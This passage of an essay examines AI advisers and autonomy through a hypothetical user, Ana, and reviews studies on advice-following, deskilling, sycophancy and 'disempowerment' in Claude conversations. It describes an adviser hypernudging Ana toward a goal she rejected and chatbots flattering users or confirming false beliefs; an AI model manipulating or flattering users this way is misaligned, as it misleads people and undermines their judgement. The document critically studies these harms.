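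For Ana, a hypernudge might start by making a month's delay the default. If she changed the date, the adviser could show her an interview with an exhausted nurse. If that didn't work, it could wait until late on a Sunday, when, according to its records, she tends to doubt herself, and mention her pension. Each message could be true and easy to ignore, but together they would form a campaign that stops only when she gives in. An assessment of the default alone, like the one in the table, would miss this.

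Yeung objects that companies may use such methods for their own ends, and that one company can steer millions of people at once. She also argues that even well-intended nudges bypass people's reasoning when they exploit cognitive weaknesses, and so show contempt for people's ability to run their own affairs. She doubts that privacy notices and consent forms solve the problem. But her comparison with Google Maps also shows when constant adjustment is harmless. The driver chose the destination and the software only helps her get there, whereas Ana's adviser keeps adjusting its advice to move her toward a goal she has rejected.

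Sunstein's usual reply to such objections is that some steering is inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some form. Ana's letter must have some date even if she doesn't pick one. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, responds that many old cities took shape without a planner, so urban planning isn't inevitable just because cities have layouts. Likewise, the letter may need a date, but the adviser doesn't have to choose one that will keep Ana in accounting. It could ask her for a date instead. Koralus grants that asking about everything would overtax people's attention, which makes defaults reasonable for small matters but hardly for a resignation.

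### Respect

Other critics object to steering people even when it works. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who accept that people's decision-making is flawed but still regard an organised effort to shape their choices as disrespectful social control. Quong similarly thinks that acting on a negative judgement about someone's competence diminishes her moral status, by which he means her standing as someone able to form and pursue her own plans, not her record of success.

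*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) replies that a state doesn't diminish anyone's status by acting on a *justified* negative judgement. It also argues that general laws have an advantage over paternalism between individuals, because they discriminate less between people, carry less risk of stigma and avoid a troubling relationship between the paternalist and the person concerned. An adviser that holds Ana's letter because of her history of impulsive decisions is acting on a judgement about her in particular, which a seat-belt law doesn't involve.

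The two sides of the debate therefore conflict over personalisation. Fitting an adviser's steering more closely to Ana probably reduces its mistakes about her, but also makes the steering more of a judgement on her personally. A company could make the steering less personal by applying the same short delay to everyone's resignation letters, though this would annoy people who don't need one.

### If the adviser never erred

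Many objections to steering depend on the adviser making mistakes. An adviser that never made any would know whether Ana belonged to the lucky quarter and would never mistake a considered preference for a bias. Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best would no longer count against it, but the worry about whose interests it serves would remain.

Suppose the AI adviser is also loyal to Ana and infallible about everything that is good for her, not just her satisfaction scores. If making her own decisions is good for her, the adviser would take that into account and steer her less.

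If the adviser judged better than every human being, the charge that mild steering is insulting would be weaker. Few people feel insulted that a calculator is better at arithmetic than they are, and a default that applied to everyone would not single Ana out as incompetent. Deleting her letter would still be insulting, because it would treat her explicit instruction as if it didn't count.

Estlund's objection is unaffected, since it already grants that the expert is right. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, attributes to some liberals the argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are good, and this argument is unaffected too. Someone who cares only about welfare will reject both arguments. Defenders of the right have to accept that it will leave some people, like the patient who refuses a necessary operation, with worse lives than they could have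 had.

None of these objections applies to an adviser that tells Ana everything it knows and explains why she will regret resigning. She could also give the adviser permission in advance to hold any such letter for a week, and holding it would then no longer meet Dworkin's second condition. If the adviser never erred, she would have an excellent reason to give that permission, but that reason alone would not amount to consent.

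## Does following better advice make a person less autonomous?

Suppose the letter goes out, Ana becomes a nurse, and a year into the job she rates her life a 5, as the adviser forecast. She decides that the adviser knows better than she does and that she will now follow it in everything. It tells her which flat to rent, what to cook, which friends to see more of and when to go back to accounting. Its advice is good, and it hides nothing from her. None of this is paternalism, because Ana asks for every recommendation and could ignore any of them, but she may have stopped governing her own life.

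### Four accounts of autonomy

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving didn't move him acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on this idea. Roughly, a person is autonomous if she can reflect on her desires and accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones, and nobody has subverted her reflection. Ana meets these conditions; she wants to do what the adviser recommends and, on reflection, is glad to be someone who does. Dworkin held that a person who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone.

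But a company could have planted Ana's wish to defer, along with her gladness about it. John Christman therefore looks at how a desire came about. In his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing was stopping her from reflecting. Ana's wish grew out of a forecast that came true, so she probably passes this test too. She would fail if the company had trained the adviser to flatter her whenever she gave in, and if she would be angry to find out, even with identical recommendations. The test gets harder to apply over time, because after ten years Ana may do most of her reflecting with the adviser.

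In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, which requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Danaher applies these conditions to software that helps people choose in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018). He thinks it can improve their options, for example by cutting hundreds of flats down to a few that suit them. He takes the condition about mental abilities to require that people understand the rationale for their choices. Someone who picks from several recommendations still reflects on her reasons, but someone who follows a single one without understanding it may not. Ana, who asks for a single recommendation, has most of what Raz thinks an autonomous life requires, but it is doubtful that she is living autonomously.

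On *relational* accounts, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, a person's autonomy depends on her relations to others. Marina Oshana argues that someone who lives under another's power isn't autonomous, however contented she is. Andrea Westlund asks whether a deferential person can answer for her deference. Suppose a friend asks Ana why she does whatever the adviser says. Westlund would count Ana as autonomous if she can discuss the adviser's record and take objections seriously, but not if she can only repeat that it knows best or has to ask it for a reply.

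So Ana is autonomous according to Dworkin, probably according to Christman, and possibly according to all four. Dworkin's test seems too easy, since a happy member of a cult could pass it. Oshana's seems too strict for a nun who has thought carefully about her vow of obedience. Westlund's test better distinguishes the cult member from the nun, and a friend could apply it to Ana.

### Mill on choosing for oneself

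In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Someone who chooses it himself has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs to decide, judge between the options, and then be firm enough to stick to his choice. Ana's adviser now does all of this for her except sticking to the choice. Mill grants that a person might end up on a good path without using these faculties, but he thinks it matters what kind of people we are as well as what we do.

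Choosing for oneself may be good in itself, or it may be good because it trains judgement. Mill believed both. He called individuality one of the elements of well-being, and he said that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. A hypothetical case separates the two claims. Ana is 90 and has a month to live, and an AI adviser would plan the month better than she would. Planning it herself won't train her for anything. If it still seems better that she does, choosing must have some value of its own.

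Many people would probably say that planning her own month has some value for Ana in itself. A hedonist would reply that it is good for her only if she enjoys it. Even people who disagree with the hedonist may think the value is small for most decisions, since letting a machine pick an electricity tariff doesn't make anyone's life worse.

The training claim covers more decisions but is less demanding, because Ana has to make only enough of them herself to stay in practice. She may not even need the practice if the adviser is always there and always better. But she would still need good judgement to notice if the adviser went wrong.

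Mill thought people should learn from others' experience, but that adults should interpret it for themselves. He gave three reasons: other people's experience may be too narrow, it may not suit the person, and following a custom merely because it is the custom doesn't develop the person who follows it. Better data would weaken the first two reasons but not the third.

### Do people lose skills they hand over?

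The writer Nicholas Carr argues that automation weakens the abilities it replaces. Danaher describes one of the experiments Carr cites, in which people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. On-screen prompts about which moves were allowed made people faster at first, but those who had worked without prompts went on to make fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better eight months later.

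Not every tool has this effect. David Krakauer, whom Danaher also discusses, compares the abacus with the calculator. Skilled abacus users learn to picture the abacus and can then do sums without it, whereas using a calculator teaches no such skill. Ana could use her adviser like an abacus by studying its reasons until she could supply them herself, but she reads only the recommendation.

Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. In examinations done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% during the three months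 after. Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed, perhaps in ways the researchers could not correct for. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

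| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first period to the last. They suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish doctors were still using it in some examinations. But the Norwegian trial could easily have missed a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

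A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline. The comment *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

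Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose the Polish doctors gained the same 8 points with AI and lost 6 without it. Their detection rate, 28.4% before AI, would be 36.4% with it and 22.4% without it, so they would do better overall than before if they used AI in more than 6/14, or 43%, of their examinations. The Polish study suggests that some doctors in such trials may already have lost skill, which would make AI look better by comparison. If all the doctors in those trials had lost 6 points, the Polish doctors would reach only 30.4% with AI and would need it in 75% of examinations to break even.

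Danaher reasons similarly about his own money. His bank's software now tracks his spending, so he has stopped trying to do it in his head. He doesn't mind losing the ability, because he hated the task and now saves more. He thinks a skill is worth keeping up if you value using it or are likely to lose access to the tool.

Nobody can work out Ana's break-even point, since no test like a biopsy can show whether she chose the right career. She also gets less practice than the doctors, who examined patients every week, because few people choose a career more than once or twice. If anything maintains Ana's judgement, it is probably small decisions, such as whether to take an extra shift or make up with a friend, and she has handed those over too. This suggests that she would lose more skill by following the adviser in everything than by following it only on careers, though no trial has tested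 this.

### Effective but not self-governing

Philipp Koralus distinguishes autonomy from agency, which he defines as the ability to take effective means to your ends. In a January 2026 lecture published by Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he argues that people get more done when they involve AI further up their chain of judgement. Giving it a high-level goal often works better than giving it detailed instructions, and it can suggest alternatives they hadn't considered. But at some point the judgement is no longer theirs, and they have switched on what he calls "autocomplete for life".

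Ana's agency has improved since she began to defer. She lives in a better flat and wastes less money. Someone who refuses all help and researches every decision alone may get very little done, especially if she competes with people who use AI.

Koralus suggests that a judgement is your own if you would stand by it, by your own standards, after considering an appropriate range of questions, whoever raises them. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry and choosing fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would have made the same choice after long reflection, so it is his own even though he barely thought about it. If a banner showing the area's most popular dish had made him afraid of missing out, he might have ordered that dish instead and been unable to defend the choice later.

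By this test, Ana's dinners may be as much her own as if she had planned them. Her decision to return to accounting is a harder case, because she has never asked herself the questions that might change her mind. An adviser that knew her well enough could limit its recommendations to those she would stand by however much she questioned them. Mill would still object, even though all her judgements would then pass Koralus's test without any effort from her.

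### Who controls the adviser

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. Pettit calls this *domination*. Ana's adviser may serve her interests today, but the company that runs it could change its recommendations tomorrow. If she wouldn't notice the change, or couldn't manage without the adviser, she depends on the company's goodwill. Good advice doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since Ana will check less often as her trust grows. The Prindle Institute (2023) similarly warns, in a piece about an AI companion called Pi, that a relationship people control at first can turn into dependence and servitude.

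Danaher thinks critics exaggerate the danger. He argues that for centuries the Church controlled ordinary Europeans' options far more tightly than any technology company does now. He adds that it is easier to find out who is responsible for an abuse when only a few well-known companies control the technology, and that nobody has to use an AI assistant. But he wrote this in 2018, before people could ask a chatbot about every part of their lives. The comparison with the Church also shows only that this kind of power is old, not that it is harmless, since most people today would say it made those Europeans less free.

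Pettit's remedy for domination is to put checks on power. The company would have less power over Ana if the law prohibited secret changes to the adviser, if she could take her records to a competitor, or if outsiders certified its advice, as Erler and Müller suggest. But these checks work best if Ana can tell when she should leave. Koralus warns that a system involved in most of a person's decisions may shape the criteria she uses to evaluate them, including whether to keep using the system.

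### Relying on others

Advice can also make people more autonomous. If Ana had wanted to be a nurse because she thought nurses worked regular hours, learning the truth would have helped her act on what she valued. Danaher adds that people who are short of money or time tend to think less clearly about other things, and that an assistant could relieve some of that pressure. These are good arguments for an adviser that corrects mistakes and handles paperwork, but weaker arguments for one that replaces Ana's judgement even when she is rested and has all the facts.

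People have always relied on others, and Danaher points out that our preferences are never entirely of our own making. In a 1784 essay, Kant complained about people who let a book understand for them, a pastor be their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. Few people now think they lose their autonomy by following a doctor's diet. But advice from a book, a pastor and a doctor will sometimes conflict, and then the person has to decide which to believe. Someone who relies on a single adviser for everything rarely has to do this.

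### Deciding to defer

Even if Ana understands none of the adviser's recommendations, she may understand why she follows them. Danaher argues that someone who defers this way still controls the decision to defer. He sees a serious problem only if deferring becomes completely automatic, and even then he finds it hard to say what is wrong. People already do many things automatically, such as saying "I love you" back to a partner without thinking. He asks why, if that is acceptable, anyone should object to a machine that also bypasses conscious thought. *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, a reply to Danaher, disputes that the two cases are equivalent. One difference is that Ana's habits usually change slowly, through her own actions, while a company can change her adviser overnight.

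People can also use deference to protect their own decisions. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Philosophers and doctors call such arrangements *Ulysses contracts*. For example, a patient with recurring psychosis might ask her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses. Ana would be making a similar contract if she allowed the adviser to hold any resignation letter for a week.

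But a Ulysses contract names a particular danger and ends when that danger has passed. Ana's resolution to follow the adviser in everything names no danger and has no set end. Krakauer uses another episode from the *Odyssey* to describe what AI recommendations could do to people. Some of the sailors eat the lotus, which is so delicious that they no longer care about going home. Ulysses, by contrast, gives up control only for a while, in order to reach his goal. Even a sailor who chose the lotus freely would not be governing his life afterwards. Whether Ana is more like Ulysses or the sailors depends on whether she still has aims of her own that could lead her to dismiss the adviser.

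### Living by the Claude

Some people have at least pretended to defer as much as Ana does. In late 2024, a post on X described high school students who carry AI everywhere, constantly ask it what to do, and "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". According to Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, the post was a joke, but hundreds of people online then adopted the role and the motto.

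The essay gives four arguments that a defender of the "Claude Boys" could make: people neglect large numbers of distant victims, rely on moral intuitions that evolved for small tribes, fail to coordinate, and fail to satisfy even their own preferences. The first three mainly concern what people owe to others. The fourth applies directly to Ana, who has just spent a year in a job she turned out not to enjoy much.

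Like Mill, the essay replies that people develop by making their own choices. This won't convince anyone who thinks only results matter, but they might be convinced by the essay's point that if an AI system shapes people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them, their satisfaction is weaker evidence that its advice was good. Suppose Ana rates her life an 8 after ten years of following the adviser. It may have found what suits her, or she may have learned to want whatever it recommends.

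A Claude Boy who is proud of his way of life might still pass Dworkin's test, but he would fail Westlund's if his only answer to a critic was the motto.

### What Ana could safely hand over

Ana can follow the adviser on some decisions and not on others. How much autonomy she would give up by following it depends on the decision, as these four examples show.

| Decision | What she would lose by handing it over | Could she reverse it? | Could she tell if the advice was bad? |
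|---|---|---|---|
| Which electricity tariff to choose | Almost nothing | Yes, when the contract ends | Yes, by comparing bills |
| How to invest her pension | Little, if she finds it boring | Yes, but not past losses | Partly, by comparing returns over many years |
| What to write to her brother when he is grieving | The attention that makes the message worth sending | No, once he has read it | Often, because she knows him |
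| Whether to go back to accounting | Part of the authorship of her working life | Yes, at the cost of some years | Only roughly, since she can't live both lives |

Evan Selinger, another critic whom Danaher discusses, argues that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking about the other person. Ana's message to her brother is an example. A machine could write him a kinder letter than she would, but that letter could still lack the thought he wanted from her.

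Reversing a single decision is different from giving up the habit of deferring. Ana may be able to leave accounting again, but to stop following the adviser altogether she would need another source of advice and enough confidence to decide alone. She would be safer deferring for a fixed period, say until she has settled into her next job, and then deciding whether to continue.

Ana's ability to judge the advice may matter most, because it also protects her if the company changes the adviser. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, since Sánchez describes a trial in which incorrect advice from a language model misled even doctors who had trained in AI literacy. Ana would probably do better to form her own view before seeing the adviser's recommendation on a few decisions each month, including some where she expects to agree with it. If she no longer has a view to compare with the recommendation,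 she has handed over too much.

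## What happens to people who take personal advice from AI?

Ana plans to follow her adviser in everything, for years. Researchers have mostly studied lighter use. They have had people talk to a chatbot once, or once a day for five days, and have analysed the conversations of people who use one by choice. These studies show that many people act on the advice, but they provide much less evidence about whether people are better off for it.

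### Do people act on the advice?

In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 75.6% of people said they had followed a chatbot's advice. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied GPT-4o's instructions between these groups, for example by telling it to suggest concrete steps. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants came back and said whether they had followed the advice.

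In the control group, where the topic was a hobby, GPT-4o still made suggestions, and 59.5% of people said they had followed them. So part of the 75.6% reflects how easily people say yes to this question. Someone who complained of bad sleep and then went to bed early twice could count as having followed the advice, and so could someone who quit their job. Nobody checked what participants had done, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was wanted.

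People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each person's main piece of advice was, and more than 60% followed even the high-stakes advice. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. This may have been reasonable, since someone in serious trouble has more reason to act and the advice may have been sound. People followed career advice less often than health advice (64.8% against 73.0%), perhaps because few can change much about their job within three weeks.

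Some participants may have already planned to do everything GPT-4o advised. But participants who found the advice surprising were slightly more likely to follow it, which suggests that it gave at least some of them a new idea.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of repeated conversations with a chatbot. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants grew more willing to take its advice and came to find it more competent and useful. The changes were small. Willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, or 0.3 between the first day and the last. About one in ten people dropped out, and they may have been those who liked the chatbot least.

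Both teams tested *personalisation*, which means adapting the chatbot's answers to information about the user. In the UK trial, some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that was given their demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about the area they wanted to discuss. Of these participants, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others.

The DeepMind trial suggests the opposite. One group's chatbot had a profile based on a long survey of the person's life and personality, another's had summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and a third's had neither. On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than people in the third group, by 0.41 and 0.35 standard deviations. By the last day, the survey group had closed about half of its gap with the third group.

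Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them too soon. But this can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. A more convincing explanation, from a footnote in the paper, is that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers. Those instructions may have made the advice worse or just more irritating.

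The two trials also personalised advice with different kinds of information. GPT-4o had information about the problem each person chose to bring. DeepMind's participants had to discuss a set topic each day, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot that had general facts about them or what they had said on other topics. Ana would probably get more use from an adviser that has been told about her night shifts than from one that has been told she likes gardening.

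Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close DeepMind's participants felt to the chatbot, how comfortable they were asking it for advice, or how much they regretted telling it things. It may have changed how much they told it, since the number of personal disclosures in the transcripts rose faster in the memory group than in the unpersonalised group. People in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate, however. If this result holds up, people may be poor judges of how much they have revealed to an adviser that remembers them.

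Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But wrong advice can also come with reasons that sound good.

### Does the advice help?

AI advice looks good to people who give advice for a living. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with human replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The human replies were the top-voted reply to each post and another highly rated one. The judges were 161 teachers, personnel staff, coaches, counsellors and similar professionals, who did not know which replies came from a machine. They rated both models above both human replies for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and fit to the person. The models' lead grew when the judges considered which advice would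 help most over several months. GPT-5, the newer model, scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on most ratings.

The models' lead may partly reflect length. In a subset of 25 posts, the top Reddit replies averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's averaged 191. In a second experiment, 49 judges compared edited versions of these replies. When a language model edited the Reddit replies on its own, they grew to an average of 317 words, and the judges ranked them best overall. When it followed suggestions from the first group of judges and kept the replies to about 120 words, the edited replies ranked last. Longer replies may be better because they cover more, but the judges could not tell whether any of the advice made anyone more disciplined.

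Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and related matters into a single score. At the follow-up, the advice groups scored 0.02 lower than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any average difference was tiny.

This also limits how much the advice can have helped the people who followed it. If it helped only them, and talking about hobbies had no lasting effect, then:

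average benefit to each follower = difference between the groups / share who followed the advice

Even at the favourable end of the interval, this is 0.04/0.756, or about 0.05.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, by 0.11, but in the hobby group the difference was 0.17. People who follow suggestions may have been more ready to change something, and might have had a better few weeks anyway.

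The immediate effect on well-being is less clear than the paper suggests. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. The abstract says that advice temporarily reduced well-being, while the discussion says that the conversations temporarily boosted it. The gap is consistent with people feeling worse after talking about their problems, but also with everyone feeling better and the hobby group improving most. It is unsurprising that talking about a personal problem for 20 minutes would cheer people up less than talking about a hobby. The gap had disappeared by the follow-up.

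The trial does not establish that the advice was useless. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was better or worse than talking to a friend or spending the 20 minutes thinking the problem over alone. Three weeks may also be too short for the benefits to appear. Someone whom GPT-4o had persuaded to move to the right career might still have been in her old job at the follow-up. In Levitt's coin-toss experiment, the benefit of important changes was clear at six months but not at two.

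The trial did not find lasting harm either. In each group, including the hobby group, about 6 to 8% of participants became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. But the researchers had a second model check every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. Ordinary chatbots may lack this safeguard. Without it, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

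### Would people rather ask a chatbot than a friend?

DeepMind's participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert for advice, before and after the five days. Akbulut and colleagues report that by the end participants were most comfortable asking the chatbot. After adjusting for their initial ratings, comfort was 0.62 points lower with friends and 0.66 points lower with experts than with the chatbot.

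Because these figures are adjusted for starting comfort, they are a better guide to how comfort shifted than to which adviser people preferred. In the researchers' model, each extra point of comfort beforehand predicts an extra 0.55 points afterwards. If someone had started out 2 points more comfortable with friends than with the chatbot, the model would predict that they would still be about 0.5 points more comfortable with friends afterwards (0.55 × 2 − 0.62).

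The shift matters more for Ana, since people who stop asking friends for advice lose a way to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues say that people became less comfortable asking others for advice in the memory group and the unpersonalised group, but not in the group whose chatbot had a survey profile. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. That is possible, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and five days of discussing strained relationships and boundaries could make people warier of their friends whoever they talked to.

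Participants also came to find it more acceptable to share intimate information with chatbots and to seek care and friendship from them. Their views on seeking advice from chatbots changed less, perhaps because people who sign up for such a study already find that acceptable.

### When the chatbot takes your side

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than be accurate. It is harder to spot in personal advice than in a factual error, such as agreeing that Nice is the capital of France. If Ana describes a quarrel with her brother and the adviser replies that she did what was right for her, the adviser has heard only her side, and she can't look up whether it is correct.

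Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2026, measured this kind of sycophancy in 11 language models. They counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done:

endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / replies that clearly endorse it or clearly do not

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 47% higher. The models' rate counts only replies that took a clear side, which the median model did on only 885 of the questions.

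The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. This looks bad, but it would be easier to interpret alongside a second set of posts on which the forum had sided with the writer. If the models had cleared 95% of those writers, they would be too lenient but still able to distinguish the two kinds of case. Clearing 51% again would mean that their verdicts were unrelated to the forum's.

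Two experiments tested what such replies do to people. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person in the wrong. Some saw an AI reply that endorsed this person's behaviour, and others saw one that did not. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the other version.

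| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, but those results are more informative because people know more about their own lives and care more about being right. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain how it changed people's minds.

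Participants said what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they apologised. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the critical version may have caused some of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. Nobody heard the other side of the real conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have misled some participants who were in the right. The second experiment does show that a short conversation can shift how people see their own quarrels, and that the direction depends on how the chatbot is set up.

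Other research suggests the effects may build up. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which longer exposure to sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with human company.

### How often do conversations put people's judgement at risk?

Trials show what a chatbot can do to people under conditions that researchers choose. To see what happens when people choose for themselves, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of *disempowerment*. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

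1. her beliefs about it are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

Researchers can't usually tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, rated three kinds of potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

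| Kind of potential | How it arises | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could give the user false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets the chatbot judge what is right or good | The user systematically relies on it for moral judgement |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or messages that should express their values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

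Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two types each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.076%. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all of Claude's users is therefore a poor measure of the risk to people who ask it how to live.

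These figures measure how people use the chatbot more than how it affects them. Ana would count as severe for action distortion because she hands over decisions about her home, friends and career, even if she would stand by every one of them after long reflection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't always disempowering. Under their definition, whether it disempowers Ana depends on whether the results fit her values.

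They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then came back to say it had not sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition.

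Such regret was much less common among users with distorted beliefs, most of whom kept them. People who regret a false belief have usually stopped holding it, so regret is a poor way to detect the worst cases. Even people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, or may do so in a new conversation, which the researchers would not have connected to the old one. The researchers therefore think the true rates are probably higher.

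The rates could also be too high, because the grading is rough. On a test set, over 95% of the model's grades were within one step of a human's, but on a four-step scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every grade except "severe". Even a few false alarms would matter with events this rare. If the model marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, about two thirds of the 0.076% would be mistakes.

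Two of the four researchers, McCain and lead author Sharma, worked at Anthropic. The company has an interest in how the results look, though they are not especially flattering to Claude. Outsiders can't check the results against the transcripts, which are private. But hardly anyone outside the company could have done the research, and the team published its grading instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots.

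### Why users like it

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average, and this was true for all three kinds. These ratings therefore give companies no commercial reason to prevent conversations that put users' judgement at risk.

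Ratings were also above average when users apparently came to believe something false. They were well below average when users acted against their values, probably because the researchers identified many of those cases by the users' regret. Users seem to give a chatbot lower ratings once they notice that it has misled them, but this doesn't help users who never notice.

Rated conversations are not typical, and a person in trouble may give a thumbs up because the chatbot was kind, not because it made her decision for her. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to the sycophantic version. In both experiments, people rated its replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

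Such preferences matter because they are used in training. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people like, then use its scores to shape the chatbot. Sharma's team tested one of these models on 360 invented conversations in which the user invited a disempowering reply. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. Raw approval ratings would suggest a worse result, but this part of training still did little to discourage such replies.

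In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Both the models and the people using them changed during that year, and users may have become more willing to discuss painful subjects.

The UK trial gives weaker evidence that flattery makes people more compliant. Overall sycophancy did not predict who followed GPT-4o's advice. When the researchers later split sycophancy into parts, more flattery and more validation were associated with following the advice more, but results from this kind of search often fail to replicate.

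### Does people's own judgement get worse?

Unlike the colonoscopy researchers, who tested doctors without AI, none of these researchers gave people a new problem to solve without the chatbot. The closest measure in the DeepMind trial was people's confidence in their ability to cope, though people can lose skill without losing confidence. That confidence was much the same with and without personalisation, but the trial had no group that avoided chatbots, so it could not show whether five days of advice had changed it.

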